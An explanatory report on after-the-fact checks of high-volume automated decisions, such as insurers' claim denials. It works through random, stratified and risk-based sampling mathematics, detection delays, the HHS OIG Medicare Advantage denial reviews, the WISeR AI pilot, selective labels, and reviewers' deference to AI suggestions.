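# Sampling, periodic audits and after-the-fact fixes as checks on high-volume AI decisions

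## What after-the-fact checking of AI decisions consists of

Insurers, banks, public agencies and online platforms use automated systems to make more decisions than their staff could read, such as denying a claim, suspending a payment or taking down a post. Usually the organisation lets the decisions take effect and checks later. People review some of the decisions, an auditor periodically examines the system, and engineers change it when someone finds a fault. After-the-fact review means any check made after a decision has taken effect.

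The drawback of after-the-fact checking is that wrong decisions keep affecting people until somebody notices. Suppose an insurer's system decides 100,000 claims a day and gets 0.5% of them wrong, while its staff can review 400 decisions a day. The system would make 500 wrong decisions a day, or 20,000 over 40 days if nothing changed. The staff could not review every decision, because a single day's decisions would take them 250 days.

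### Decisions, errors and harms

A decision here is one output of an automated system that affects a person or that somebody acts on. Denied claims and driving manoeuvres count, but a draft letter that a clerk reads and throws away does not.

An error is a decision that is wrong by a stated standard, and the error rate is the share of all decisions that are errors. An insurer's denial of a claim can be right under the wording of the policy but wrong under consumer law, so the insurer has to choose a standard before it can report an error rate.

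Some errors harm nobody, because the insurer corrects them before the money is due, and some harm only the insurer, which pays a claim it did not owe. Official definitions of an AI incident are still mostly based on harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared the main ones in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" similarly. Neither definition covers near misses, but the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, accepts them.

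A review team that counts a decision as an error only once it has caused harm will miss the most useful errors to find, which are those that have not hurt anybody yet.

Sidhu and colleagues also list as unsolved the question of whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. Suppose a single misread clause produced all 20,000 of the insurer's wrong denials. The engineers would have one fault to fix, but the people correcting the denials would have 20,000 files to work through, and an incident log with a single entry would be little help to them.

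### Why one fault repeats

Claims handlers tend to make different mistakes. One misreads a clause, another overlooks attachments, a third gets careless late in the day, and a claimant who complains will often reach a colleague who does not share the mistake. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, describe algorithms as replacing this idiosyncratic judgement with consistency. Mistakes become consistent too, so if the software applies a clause wrongly, it does so in every claim the clause covers, from the day of release. The difference is one of degree, since people can also share mistakes, as when a badly written manual misleads a whole department.

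A program built from fixed rules repeats its mistakes exactly, and a language model can also repeat its mistakes, even though it generates text with an element of chance. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had answered wrongly and drew 15 more answers to each with the randomness switched on. They called an error self-consistent when all 15 answers meant the same as the original wrong one. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 model families, larger models made far fewer of the errors that varied between tries, but self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. Those models are now old and the questions were trivia and science, so the frequencies are a poor guide to a claims system in 2026, but asking the same model again is probably still a weak test of its answer.

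Using a different model to check decisions helps less than one might hope, because models share some of their errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance, and more accurate models shared more of their errors. Tan and colleagues found that a large Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that one Qwen model consistently got wrong. The two figures are compatible because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. An insurer that uses a second model to screen the first would get a somewhat independent check, but how independent depends on the pair.

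Repeated errors can also be easier to find and correct. Hedden and Raghavan argue that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect and remove, because the outcomes trace back to one ranking. Their argument is theoretical and concerns hiring, but a similar one applies to insurance claims. Once the insurer knows which clause the software misread, it can search its records for every claim where that clause applied, which it couldn't do for the mistakes of fifty tired people.

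### Three controls after the fact, and two before it

Sampling means that reviewers take a fraction of the decisions, 0.4% at the insurer, and judge each one against the standard. If they pick decisions at random, with known probabilities, they can estimate the overall error rate. If they pick decisions that look suspicious, they find more errors per hour but learn less about the overall rate. Either way, they miss most of the wrong decisions. A random 400 would contain about two of the day's 500, so sampling is mainly useful to the insurer for learning about the system.

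A periodic audit is a structured examination at set intervals by insiders or an outside party. It can cover things that reviewing individual claims does not reveal, such as how the system treats different groups of claimants, whether anyone documented the last change, and whether the reviewers are competent. The law requires such audits in some settings.

A corrective fix is a change to the model, its rules, its data or the software around it that stops a fault. Reviewers can reverse a wrong denial when they find one, but if the fault causes 500 a day, only a fix prevents the next day's. A fix doesn't correct past denials. Finding the people affected and correcting their cases is called redress, and takes separate work.

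After-the-fact checks are needed because testing before release cannot catch everything. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) gives the standard reasons: a system may perform differently in a new context or when connected to other tools, and developers cannot foresee every use. Testing also misses ordinary bugs. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, describes a bug that the company shipped in its programming assistant on 26 March 2026. Once a session had been idle for an hour, the bug made the assistant discard its earlier reasoning at every turn. Human and automated code reviews, several layers of tests and use by Anthropic's staff all missed it, and the company did not fix it until 10 April.

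The remaining option is to require a check before a decision takes effect. For example, a claims handler might have to sign every denial above a certain sum. Such a check can stop an individual wrong decision, which sampling almost never does. It also delays correct decisions and draws on the same pool of reviewers. The insurer's 400 reviews cover 0.4% of the claims whether they take place before or after the letters go out.

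### The timeline of a fault

Six moments in the history of a fault are worth dating. The table continues the insurer's example, and both the example and the days are invented.

| Moment | What happens at the insurer | Day |
|---|---|---|
| First wrong decision | A new release misreads a clause and denies a valid claim | 0 |
| First harm | A claimant puts off a repair she cannot afford | 3 |
| First signal | Complaints about the clause start to arrive | 9 |
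| Recognition | The claims department accepts that the system is at fault | 30 |
| Stop | A corrected release goes live, and the last wrong denial goes out | 40 |
| Repair | The last affected claimant receives her money | 120 |

The order can vary. A sample might happen to produce a signal before anyone is harmed, and repair can begin while engineers are still working on the fix.

Detection delay is the time from the first wrong decision that the fault causes to the organisation's recognition of the fault, here 30 days. Stopping delay is the time from recognition to the last wrong decision, here 10 days. Exposure is the number of wrong decisions that the system makes before the fault stops:

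exposure = decisions per day × error rate × (detection delay + stopping delay)

For the insurer that is 100,000 × 0.005 × 40 = 20,000, of which 15,000 fall before recognition and 5,000 after it. Every day cut from either delay saves 500. More reviewers reduce exposure mainly by bringing recognition forward, and they make no difference if the complaints of day 9 lie unread until day 30. Exposure also leaves out how badly each person fares. A claimant who waits until day 120 counts once, like one whose money comes on day 41. (The word has other uses. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) applies "exposure" to the extent of a system's deployment and use, which is closer to the first factor in the formula.)

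Real faults rarely keep a constant rate. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes one that changed. From 5 August 2025, Anthropic sent about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong type of server, which degraded the answers. The outputs were text and code rather than rulings on claims, but people acted on them. Users began to complain in early August. On 29 August, an unrelated change to traffic distribution increased the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the first misrouted request, and finished installing it across all platforms on 18 September. Multiplying the early 0.8% by the length of the episode would have underestimated exposure, which has to be added up day by day when the rate changes this much.

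The same case shows that a problem can go unrecognized well after the first signs of it appear. Anthropic says that it could not at first distinguish the early complaints from normal user feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Two more bugs appeared on 25 and 26 August with different symptoms, which made the reports seem contradictory.

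There is little evidence on how typical such delays are. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classified 36 public incidents as immediate (an alert fires within minutes), delayed (the failure comes to light within hours or days) or silent (people discover it weeks or months later through an audit, a complaint or a manual review). Nineteen of them (53%) were silent. A single independent researcher selected and classified the incidents, drawing partly on court records and regulatory filings, where long-hidden failures are probably over-represented. The sources also include the inquiry into the British Post Office's Horizon system, which was accounting software, not machine learning. The 53% figure is a reason to take silent faults seriously, but it supports little beyond that.

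*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger set of data, Microsoft's own incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. The AI incidents also took longer to bring under control (1.12 compared with 0.65, in a unit of time the study doesn't disclose). Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which may explain part of the gap. Most of the incidents were slow service or failed deployments, which are easier to notice than a wrong answer. Users often found the incidents that involved invalid output.

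### What practitioners told NIST

Organisations that want to shorten these delays have little settled practice to follow. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected practitioners' views on the problem for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published their report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), in March 2026. They held three workshops in April and May 2025: one with 33 specialists from federal agencies, one with 26 from outside government, and one with 157 people, held with NIST's AI Consortium. About 200 outside experts took part in all. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme. The team also reviewed 87 papers, none later than June 2025.

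The document is a record of views, and Rao and colleagues name the documentation of challenges and experts' opinions as its main contribution. It does not measure whether any monitoring method catches errors, so readers cannot use it to work out whether 400 reviews a day are enough.

It divides monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operational: whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure
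- human factors: whether the output is of high quality and the system transparent to people
- security: whether the system withstands attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it adheres to laws, rules and directives
- large-scale impacts: whether its wider effects are good for people

Counting wrong claim decisions belongs mostly under functionality, and partly under compliance where the standard is a legal one.

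Participants' most general complaint was a lack of standards. They had no trusted guidelines for methods or tools, and were often unsure what to measure. On functionality, they also reported a shortage of reliable correct answers to compare outputs with. The literature describes such answers as late, costly or unavailable. The insurer has this problem whenever the right outcome of a claim becomes clear only on appeal, months later.

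Participants also asked how often to re-evaluate a system, whether to do so on a schedule or in response to events, and whether "continuous" monitoring is really continuous. One asked how monitoring differs from an audit, so not every organisation will recognise the working distinction drawn above between sampling and periodic audit.

Rao and colleagues list scaling human monitoring alongside rapid rollouts as a separate barrier. Systems gain users and sites faster than organisations can add people to check them, qualified people are hard to hire, and keeping a human in the loop is expensive. Participants asked how to combine human judgements with those of a model acting as judge, and had no agreed answer. If the insurer's volume doubles to 200,000 claims a day and its review team stays the same size, the sampling fraction falls from 0.4% to 0.2%, while the same error rate now produces 1,000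 wrong decisions a day.

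## Choosing which decisions to review, and how many

How accurately an organisation can estimate its error rate depends on how many randomly chosen decisions its staff review, and hardly at all on the total number of decisions. If the insurer's volume doubles, 400 random reviews a day cover half as large a share of its decisions but measure the error rate about as well.

### What a random sample can reveal

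Let p be the error rate and n the number of decisions that reviewers draw at random. A single draw turns up a correct decision with probability 1 − p, so all n are correct with probability (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

chance of seeing at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If the insurer's system gets 0.5% of decisions wrong (p = 0.005) and reviewers check 400 a day (n = 400), they have about an 87% chance of finding at least one error. On roughly one day in seven, they will find none, although the system has made 500 wrong decisions. At an error rate of 0.1%, or 100 wrong decisions a day, the chance of finding at least one falls to 33%.

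The formula assumes that reviewers pick decisions at random. If they always take the first 400 claims of the morning, they will never see a fault that affects only claims arriving in the afternoon. The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every error in the decisions they check, which is optimistic.

Solving the formula for the error rate gives the rule of three, which applies to samples with no errors. The upper limit on the error rate is the value of p at which a sample of n decisions has only a 5% chance of containing no errors, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 3,000 reviews without an error, the insurer can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 0.1%. After one day of 400 reviews without an error, it can only say that the rate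 is below 0.75%, which could still mean nearly 750 wrong decisions a day.

When errors do turn up, the usual 95% margin around the estimate is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The sample size needed for a chosen margin is n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/margin². To estimate an error rate of 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points, the insurer needs about 19,100 reviews, or 48 days of work. Halving the margin requires four times as many reviews. The formula is unreliable when errors are few, but an exact calculation for two errors in 400 reviews gives a range of about 0.06% to 1.8%. A typical day's sample is therefore compatible with 60 to 1,800 wrong decisions. A month's 12,000 reviews would narrow the range to roughly 0.4% to 0.6%.

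The total number of decisions, N, affects the margin of error only through a correction factor, √((N − n)/(N − 1)), which multiplies the margin. For 400 reviews, the factor is 0.98 if the system makes 10,000 decisions, 0.998 if it makes 100,000 and 0.9998 if it makes a million. Readers can therefore learn little about how well the error rate is known from a statement such as "we review 5%". If a system makes 2,000 decisions, 5% is 100 reviews, and the error rate could still be 3% even if all of them are clean. For a million decisions, 5% is 50,000 reviews, and if those are all clean the rate is below 0.006%.

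### How many errors slip past

A sample can be used to measure the error rate or to find wrong decisions and correct them. The sampling fraction matters for the second aim, because reviewing a random share of the decisions catches about the same share of the errors. The insurer's reviewers would find about two of the 500 wrong denials each day, or about 80 over the 40 days of the fault. The other 19,920 claimants would not benefit unless someone used those 80 files to find the cause.

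Rare faults are harder to detect. Suppose a fault spoils 1 decision in 10,000, or ten a day. By the rule of three, the reviewers need about 30,000 reviews for a 95% chance of seeing it once. At 400 reviews a day that takes 75 days, in which the system makes about 750 wrong decisions. There is an even chance of seeing the fault within about 17 days, but staff may reasonably treat a single case as a one-off and want a second before they suspect the system. A 95% chance of seeing it twice takes about 47,000 reviews, or 119 days, in which the system makes nearly 1,200 wrong decisions.

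Each wrong decision has a 0.4% chance of landing in the sample, so the system makes 1/0.004 = 250 of them on average by the time reviewers see the first, and there is a 95% chance that they see one within the first 750. These numbers don't depend on how rare the fault is, because a rarer fault just takes longer to produce that many wrong decisions. If the insurer's volume doubles and its staff does not, both numbers double, to 500 and 1,500, while the wait stays at 75 days. A regulator who knows that a company reviews 5% of its decisions can therefore estimate roughly how many people a fault will reach before a random sample turns it up, which is 20 on average and 60 for 95% certainty.

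### Faults that the average hides

Suppose that 1% of the insurer's claims, 1,000 a day, come from customers on an old policy that the system misreads. It gets 200 of those claims wrong (20%) and 300 of the other 99,000 (0.3%), so its overall error rate is still 0.5%.

A random daily sample of 400 claims contains about four old-policy claims. The system now gets one in five old-policy claims wrong, so the sample includes fewer than one of these errors on average, and on 45% of days it includes none. Before the fault, when the system handled the old policy as well as the others, reviewers found 1.2 errors a day. Now they find 2, an increase nobody would notice from one day to the next.

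Stratified sampling deals with this by dividing the decisions into groups, called strata, and drawing a separate random sample from each. If the reviewers take 100 old-policy claims and 300 others, on the first day they can expect about 20 errors among the 100 and one among the 300, which makes the fault obvious.

The raw total of 21 errors in 400 reviews would now suggest an error rate of 5.25%, which is ten times too high. To correct for the oversampling, the insurer weights each reviewed decision by the number of decisions it represents. Each old-policy review represents 10 claims (1,000/100), and each other review represents 330 (99,000/300). That gives 20 × 10 + 1 × 330 = 530 wrong decisions, or 0.53% of the 100,000 claims, which is close to the true figure.

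In this example, oversampling makes the estimate slightly more precise. The standard error, the typical distance between estimate and truth, is 0.32 percentage points, compared with 0.35 for a plain random sample of the same size. If the old policy had turned out no worse than the rest, the insurer would have lost a little precision, with a standard error of 0.31 instead of 0.27.

Knowing which groups to separate is harder. Faults can be concentrated in one policy type, letter language, region, hospital or software version, and a fault in a group that nobody thought to separate stays hidden in the average. Each group also needs enough reviews of its own. If the insurer has 40 groups to watch and sets aside 100 reviews a day for them, it can examine one group properly each day, so a fault may go unexamined for 40 days.

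### Reviewing only what looks wrong

A risk-based sample consists of decisions with a warning sign, such as a large sum or an unusual diagnosis. Suppose a rule flags 2,000 claims a day, of which 100 were decided wrongly. If all 400 reviews go to flagged claims, staff will find about 20 errors a day instead of two. This is a better use of their time for correcting individual decisions.

Reviewers who check only flagged claims learn nothing about the 98,000 claims that the rule did not flag. Those contain 400 errors in this example, but the reviewers' results would look the same if they contained 4,000. If reviewers find fewer errors over time, the system could have improved or the flagging rule could have become worse at catching errors.

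The insurer can fix this by continuing to review some unflagged claims at random. If staff review 300 flagged claims and 100 unflagged ones a day, they still find about 15 errors a day among the flagged claims. Over a month, they would also find about 12 errors in the 3,000 unflagged claims they review, which suggests that the rule misses between 200 and 700 errors a day. This rough estimate is the only one the insurer has. Managers will probably be tempted to cut the random reviews, because finding about one error per 250 reviews looks like a waste.

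### A real sample: Medicare Advantage denials

The US government has drawn a sample of this kind from health insurers' decisions. Medicare is the public health insurance scheme mainly for older Americans. In its Medicare Advantage version, private insurers provide the cover for a fixed payment per member, so they keep the money when they refuse care. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) therefore set out to estimate how many refusals were for care that Medicare's rules cover. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) describes the design in enough detail to follow step by step.

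The investigators chose 15 of the largest insurers, which together had nearly 80% of Medicare Advantage members, and obtained a list of all 282,830 denials they issued from 1 to 7 June 2019. Some were refusals to approve care in advance (prior authorisation denials), and the others were refusals to pay for care the patient had already had (payment denials). The investigators split the list into seven strata and drew 250 prior authorisation denials and 250 payment denials. The figures in the last column below come from simple division.

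| Type of denial | Insurers in the stratum | Denials that week | Sampled | Denials per sampled case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorisation | 2 largest by number of denials | 5,177 | 50 | 104 |
| Prior authorisation | 4 medium-sized | 4,761 | 80 | 60 |
| Prior authorisation | 9 smallest | 2,514 | 120 | 21 |
| Payment | Largest | 150,405 | 70 | 2,149 |
| Payment | 6 medium-sized | 100,402 | 85 | 1,181 |
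| Payment | 3 small | 12,570 | 45 | 279 |
| Payment | 5 smallest | 7,001 | 50 | 140 |

HHS OIG sampled a smaller share of denials from insurers that had many, to avoid overwhelming them with requests for files. As a result, a few cases strongly affected the estimates. A different verdict on one payment case from the largest insurer would have moved the estimate for all payment denials by 1.3 percentage points.

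Seventy of the 500 cases were not meaningful denials. Some were duplicate bills, and others were bills from providers whom the insurer had already paid in another way. After weighting, they represented about 110,000 entries, or 39% of the list. Any organisation that samples from a system log should expect similar entries and decide what counts as a decision before it computes a rate.

Coding specialists checked the remaining 430 files against the rules, and physicians also examined 162 of them. HHS OIG estimated that 13.3% of denied prior authorisation requests (95% range 8.9% to 19.3%) and 18.1% of denied payment requests (11.7% to 26.8%) met Medicare's coverage rules. Those rates project to 1,631 denials of covered care and 28,949 denials of payments that were due in that week.

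Pandya, co-author of a legal commentary on the review, reports that the insurers' trade association, AHIP, called the sample "extraordinarily small" because it covered 247 prior authorisation requests from one week and raised concerns about only 33. The sample is small, which is why the range around 13.3% is wide, but even the bottom of that range is almost 9%. The millions of requests that insurers handle are irrelevant, as the correction for total volume shows. AHIP's objection to the single week is stronger. HHS OIG's annual figure of 84,812 prior authorisation denials assumes that the other 51 weeks were like the first week of June, which the sample cannot confirm. The sample was also too small to rank the insurers or to project how common each cause of error was, and HHS OIG did not attempt that projection.

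The choice of denominator matters as much as the sample size. Medicare Advantage insurers denied only 5% of prior authorisation requests in 2018, so if that rate held in 2019, the 13.3% of denials that were wrong amounts to about 0.7% of all requests. Both figures fairly describe the same errors. Sampling only denials was efficient, because a random sample of 400 requests would have included about 20 denials, of which two or three would have been wrong. But the review could not detect care that insurers approved and should have refused.

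The review covered insurers' decisions in general and did not single out AI. The causes it found included the insurers' own clinical criteria, demands for unnecessary documents, staff mistakes and wrongly programmed claims systems. In one case, software picked the wrong tax number for a physical therapy practice, so the practice appeared to be outside the insurer's network. The insurer discovered this only when HHS OIG asked for the file. It then paid the $108 claim and reported that the same error might have affected 163 other payment requests. That is a useful result from one file in a sample of 500, and sampling would work the same way with a machine-learning system.

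HHS OIG collected the files three months after the decisions but did not publish its results until April 2022, 34 months after they were made. If the insurers had kept refusing 1,631 covered requests a week, they would have refused about 240,000 over those 34 months. An outside sample this slow can inform policy, but it cannot limit how many decisions a fault affects.

### What appeals leave out

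Without a random sample, outsiders tend to judge insurers by appeals of their denials. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) did this for one service, admission to a skilled nursing facility after a hospital stay. It used June 2024 records from 19 insurers, which according to PALTmed (2026) covered about 86% of Medicare Advantage members. The insurers denied 12% of requests. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of the denials that were appealed.

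The 95% overturn rate covers only the denials that people appealed. Out of every 100 denials, people appealed 18 and won about 17. Nobody examined the other 82. If an overturned denial counts as wrong, the share of wrong denials could be anything from 17%, if all 82 were correct, to 99%, if none were. HHS OIG cautiously concluded that the overturn rate raises concerns about the denials that nobody appealed.

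Patients who appeal are not a random sample, since they probably have stronger cases than most or a doctor with time to fight. The earlier figures show roughly how much this can distort an estimate of errors. HHS OIG found in 2018 that insurers overturned about 75% of appealed denials in 2014–2016, but its random sample from 2019 put the share of wrong denials at 13% and 18%. The comparison is loose because the years differ and an insurer may overturn a denial because of new documents. Still, applying the 75% to all denials would probably have overestimated the errors at least fourfold.

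Counting successful appeals, by contrast, underestimates the number of wrong decisions. In the 2019 sample, insurers had reversed only about a fifth of the wrong prior authorisation denials within three months (343 of 1,631, after weighting). HHS OIG notes that insurers reversed every wrong denial in the sample that somebody appealed, so apparently nobody had appealed the ones that remained.

Overturn rates also vary widely by service. In a companion review from the same month, insurers overturned only 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, according to MedCity News (2026). KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that, across all services that year, people appealed 11.5% of denials and won at least partly in 80.7% of those appeals. These rates depend on who appeals and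 how readily an insurer concedes, as well as how often it was wrong.

Records of requests and appeals are more useful for deciding where to sample. HHS OIG found that the denial rate for skilled nursing averaged 12%, but was 40% for people who already lived in nursing homes and 11% for everyone else. One contractor, naviHealth, handled half of all requests and denied 14% of them, while insurers that handled requests themselves denied 11%. A high denial rate doesn't necessarily mean a high error rate, but nursing home residents would be an obvious group to sample separately in the next review of case files.

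### The missing sample of AI-assisted denials

As of autumn 2026, the US government does not appear to have published a comparable sample of AI-assisted denials. The natural place for one is WISeR, a Medicare pilot that began in six states in January 2026. In the pilot, private companies use AI to help decide whether certain treatments meet Medicare's rules, and they earn a share of the money their refusals save. A clinician must review every refusal before it goes out.

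*WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, from Medicare's administrators (CMS), says that the agency will "regularly audit participants" to verify that their decisions follow the coverage rules, and that it adjusts the companies' pay for accuracy. CMS presumably has or will have some accuracy figures, but the document gives neither a sample size nor a result.

The public information on WISeR so far concerns volume and delay. EFF, a digital rights group, obtained about 1,000 pages of WISeR records through a lawsuit. They show that two of the companies denied over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. EFF's account gives no rate of wrong denials. CMS later required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan because it had missed 72-hour deadlines, not because of its AI's accuracy, according to *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny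 of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), from the law firm Parker Poe.

A study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, summarised in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026), compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country. In the first half of 2026, epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to baseline and the other targeted services by 19.5%. Neprash said that they could not yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary".

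If physicians reviewed a random sample of 400 of the 20,000 denials, they could estimate the share that were wrong to within five percentage points, whatever that share is. They would learn nothing about patients whose doctors had stopped submitting requests, because those cases never led to a decision.

### Whether sampling is obsolete

Some writers on insurance argue that sampling belongs to a time when people made the decisions. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, Matthew Arthurs describes an insurer whose output rises from 1,000 to 5,000 decisions a week after it adopts AI. The review team does not grow to match, so the share it reviews falls from 10% to 5%, and most decisions pass without meaningful scrutiny. Arthurs warns that insurers in this position may be kidding themselves.

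The insurer in the example now reviews 250 decisions a week (5% of 5,000) instead of 100 (10% of 1,000), so it has a better estimate of its error rate than before. But it also misses more errors. At an error rate of 1%, reviewers used to miss about 9 wrong decisions a week and now miss about 47. Whether the control has weakened depends on whether the insurer wanted to measure its error rate or catch individual errors.

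FurtherAI, which sells audit automation to insurers, calls reviewing every file "the stronger default", though it concedes that sampling still makes sense in some circumstances. It says that automation cut one reinsurer's audits from 200 hours to about 110 by speeding up data gathering. Although FurtherAI is promoting its own product, the case for checking everything is serious when the aim is to find individual wrong decisions, because no affordable sample will find more than a small fraction of them. But an automated checker also makes mistakes, and to learn how many, the insurer has to have people review a random sample of its results.

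Arthurs, writing in Insurance Thought Leadership, also has something to sell, as he promotes his own books and a framework for assigning decisions to people or machines. He objects to organisations treating a sample as their whole system of control, not to sampling itself, and he argues that a review percentage is meaningless apart from the decision under review. He would first settle which decisions an AI system may make, then set the amount of review by the possible harm, and increase it after events such as a model change or a run of complaints.

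He seems right about this. Most of the problems in the examples above come from how the insurer chooses which 400 claims to review. Take the release that misreads a clause on day 0, and suppose the clause comes up in 5,000 claims a day, of which the system gets 500 wrong. A random sample of 400 would include about two of those errors, and neither would stand out. If the insurer instead used 100 of its reviews for claims that involve the clause, staff would find about ten errors on the first day, all of the same kind. To do that, they need to know which clauses the release touched, so the engineers have to tell them before it goes live.

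## Deciding whether a reviewed decision was wrong

Reviewers miss some errors in the files they check and mark some correct decisions as wrong, but the calculations so far assume that they do neither. Sensitivity is the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer marks as wrong, and specificity is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer marks as correct. When errors are as rare as the insurer's, a specificity of 99% almost triples the measured error rate.

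### Rules, experts and outcomes

A reviewer can compare a decision with a written rule, with an expert's judgement or with what happened later. Checking against a rule is usually quickest. If a policy pays for storm damage up to a fixed sum, a clerk can tell within minutes, on the day of the decision, whether the system applied the limit. Other clauses depend on phrases such as "medically necessary", and someone with the right training has to read the file to decide whether they apply. The inspector general's review of Medicare Advantage denials used both rules and expert judgement.

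By waiting to see who repays, a lender can learn a good deal about 10,000 lending decisions but not much about whether any one of them was wrong. Although repayment looks like a more objective test, a borrower with excellent prospects may fall ill and default, and a reckless one may get lucky and repay.

The choice of standard also affects how long a fault lasts. At 500 wrong decisions a day, the insurer would make another 7,000 while waiting two weeks for a physician's opinion to reveal the fault, and 90,000 while waiting six months for appeal results. It makes sense to check as much as possible against rules and save experts for cases that rules can't settle.

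### Outcomes that come late or never

Suppose a lender counts an approval as an error if the borrower defaults within a year. It cannot finish judging January's loans until the following January. Dividing all defaults so far by all loans so far makes the error rate look too low, because the newest loans have had little time to default. It is fairer to compare loans of the same age, for example by the share of each month's borrowers who miss a payment within 60 days. That gives the lender a warning after two months, although some of those borrowers will catch up and others will default later.

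It is harder to judge whether a lender was wrong to refuse a loan. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that a lender sees whether someone defaults only if it approved the loan and the applicant accepted the terms. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also arises in bail and child welfare decisions. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that child welfare agencies observe some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for the cases they chose to investigate.

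The missing outcomes can affect the error rate more than the ones the lender sees. Suppose it approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 35 of them default. Anywhere from none to all of the 300 it refused might have repaid. Judged by outcomes, between 3.5% and 33.5% of its decisions are therefore wrong.

The most direct remedy is to approve a few of the refused applicants at random. If the lender did this for 30 of the 300 and 21 repaid, it could estimate that about 210 of its refusals were wrong, with a 95% range of roughly 150 to 255. The other nine would default. A court could hardly release defendants at random to check its decisions in the same way.

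Another approach uses differences between the people who decide. A strict loan officer refuses applicants whom a lenient colleague would approve, so the colleague's files show whether such applicants repay. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this idea for training models. The approach works best if applicants reach the officers more or less by chance, and it stops working once a single AI system with a single threshold replaces all the officers.

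De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, proposed using experts' judgement in place of the missing outcomes where experts consistently agree. Experts can agree because they share a prejudice, but a rule or an expert is often the best standard available for judging refusals. A physician can compare a denied claim with the policy's wording without knowing how the patient would have fared with the treatment.

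### What to show the reviewer

The reviewer needs the claim and attachments as they stood when the system decided, the policy wording in force that day and the software version. Later documents belong in a separate part of the record. If a doctor's letter arrived a week after the denial, the claimant may be owed the money even though the system decided correctly on the evidence it had. The reviewer should record whether the claimant is owed money, so that the claim can be paid, and whether the system decided correctly, so that the engineers know whether they have anything to fix.

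The system's answer should also be stored separately, so that the reviewer can reach a decision before seeing it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the known remedies for rubber-stamping, along with asking reviewers for a written reason whether they agree or disagree with the system. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research finding that people over-rely on an AI less if they have to decide before they see its recommendation. But if the sample contains only denials, as the inspector general's did, reviewers know the system's answer before they open the file. Mixing in some approvals would hide it, but reviewers would have to check those too.

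Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested how people respond when they do see the answer. They gave each of 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise, a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. Some exercises had four correct answers and deserved an 8, while others had only one and deserved a 2. The researchers told teachers, at random, that the proposed grade came from either a colleague or an AI.

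When the proposed 5 was too harsh, teachers' own grades differed from the fair grade by an average of 1.38 points if the proposal was labeled as a colleague's and 1.58 points if it was labeled as an AI's. After adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds, the gap was 0.30 points, or 22%, wider with the AI label. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no detectable difference. This is a problem for the insurer, because a harsh grade resembles a wrongly denied claim. But the gap was large under both labels, even though the teachers only had to count the correct answers. Hiding the decision from reviewers would therefore probably help more than hiding only that an AI made it. The experiment can't confirm this, because every teacher saw a proposed grade.

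Other studies have found little or no deference. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias (excessive reliance on a machine's answer) and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online crowd workers with no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker among experts doing their usual work.

Experience doesn't reliably protect reviewers from an AI's mistakes. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 63% of scans as unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23% when an AI falsely marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both conditions. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings. But in an earlier experiment with 27 radiologists, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*,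 even very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong.

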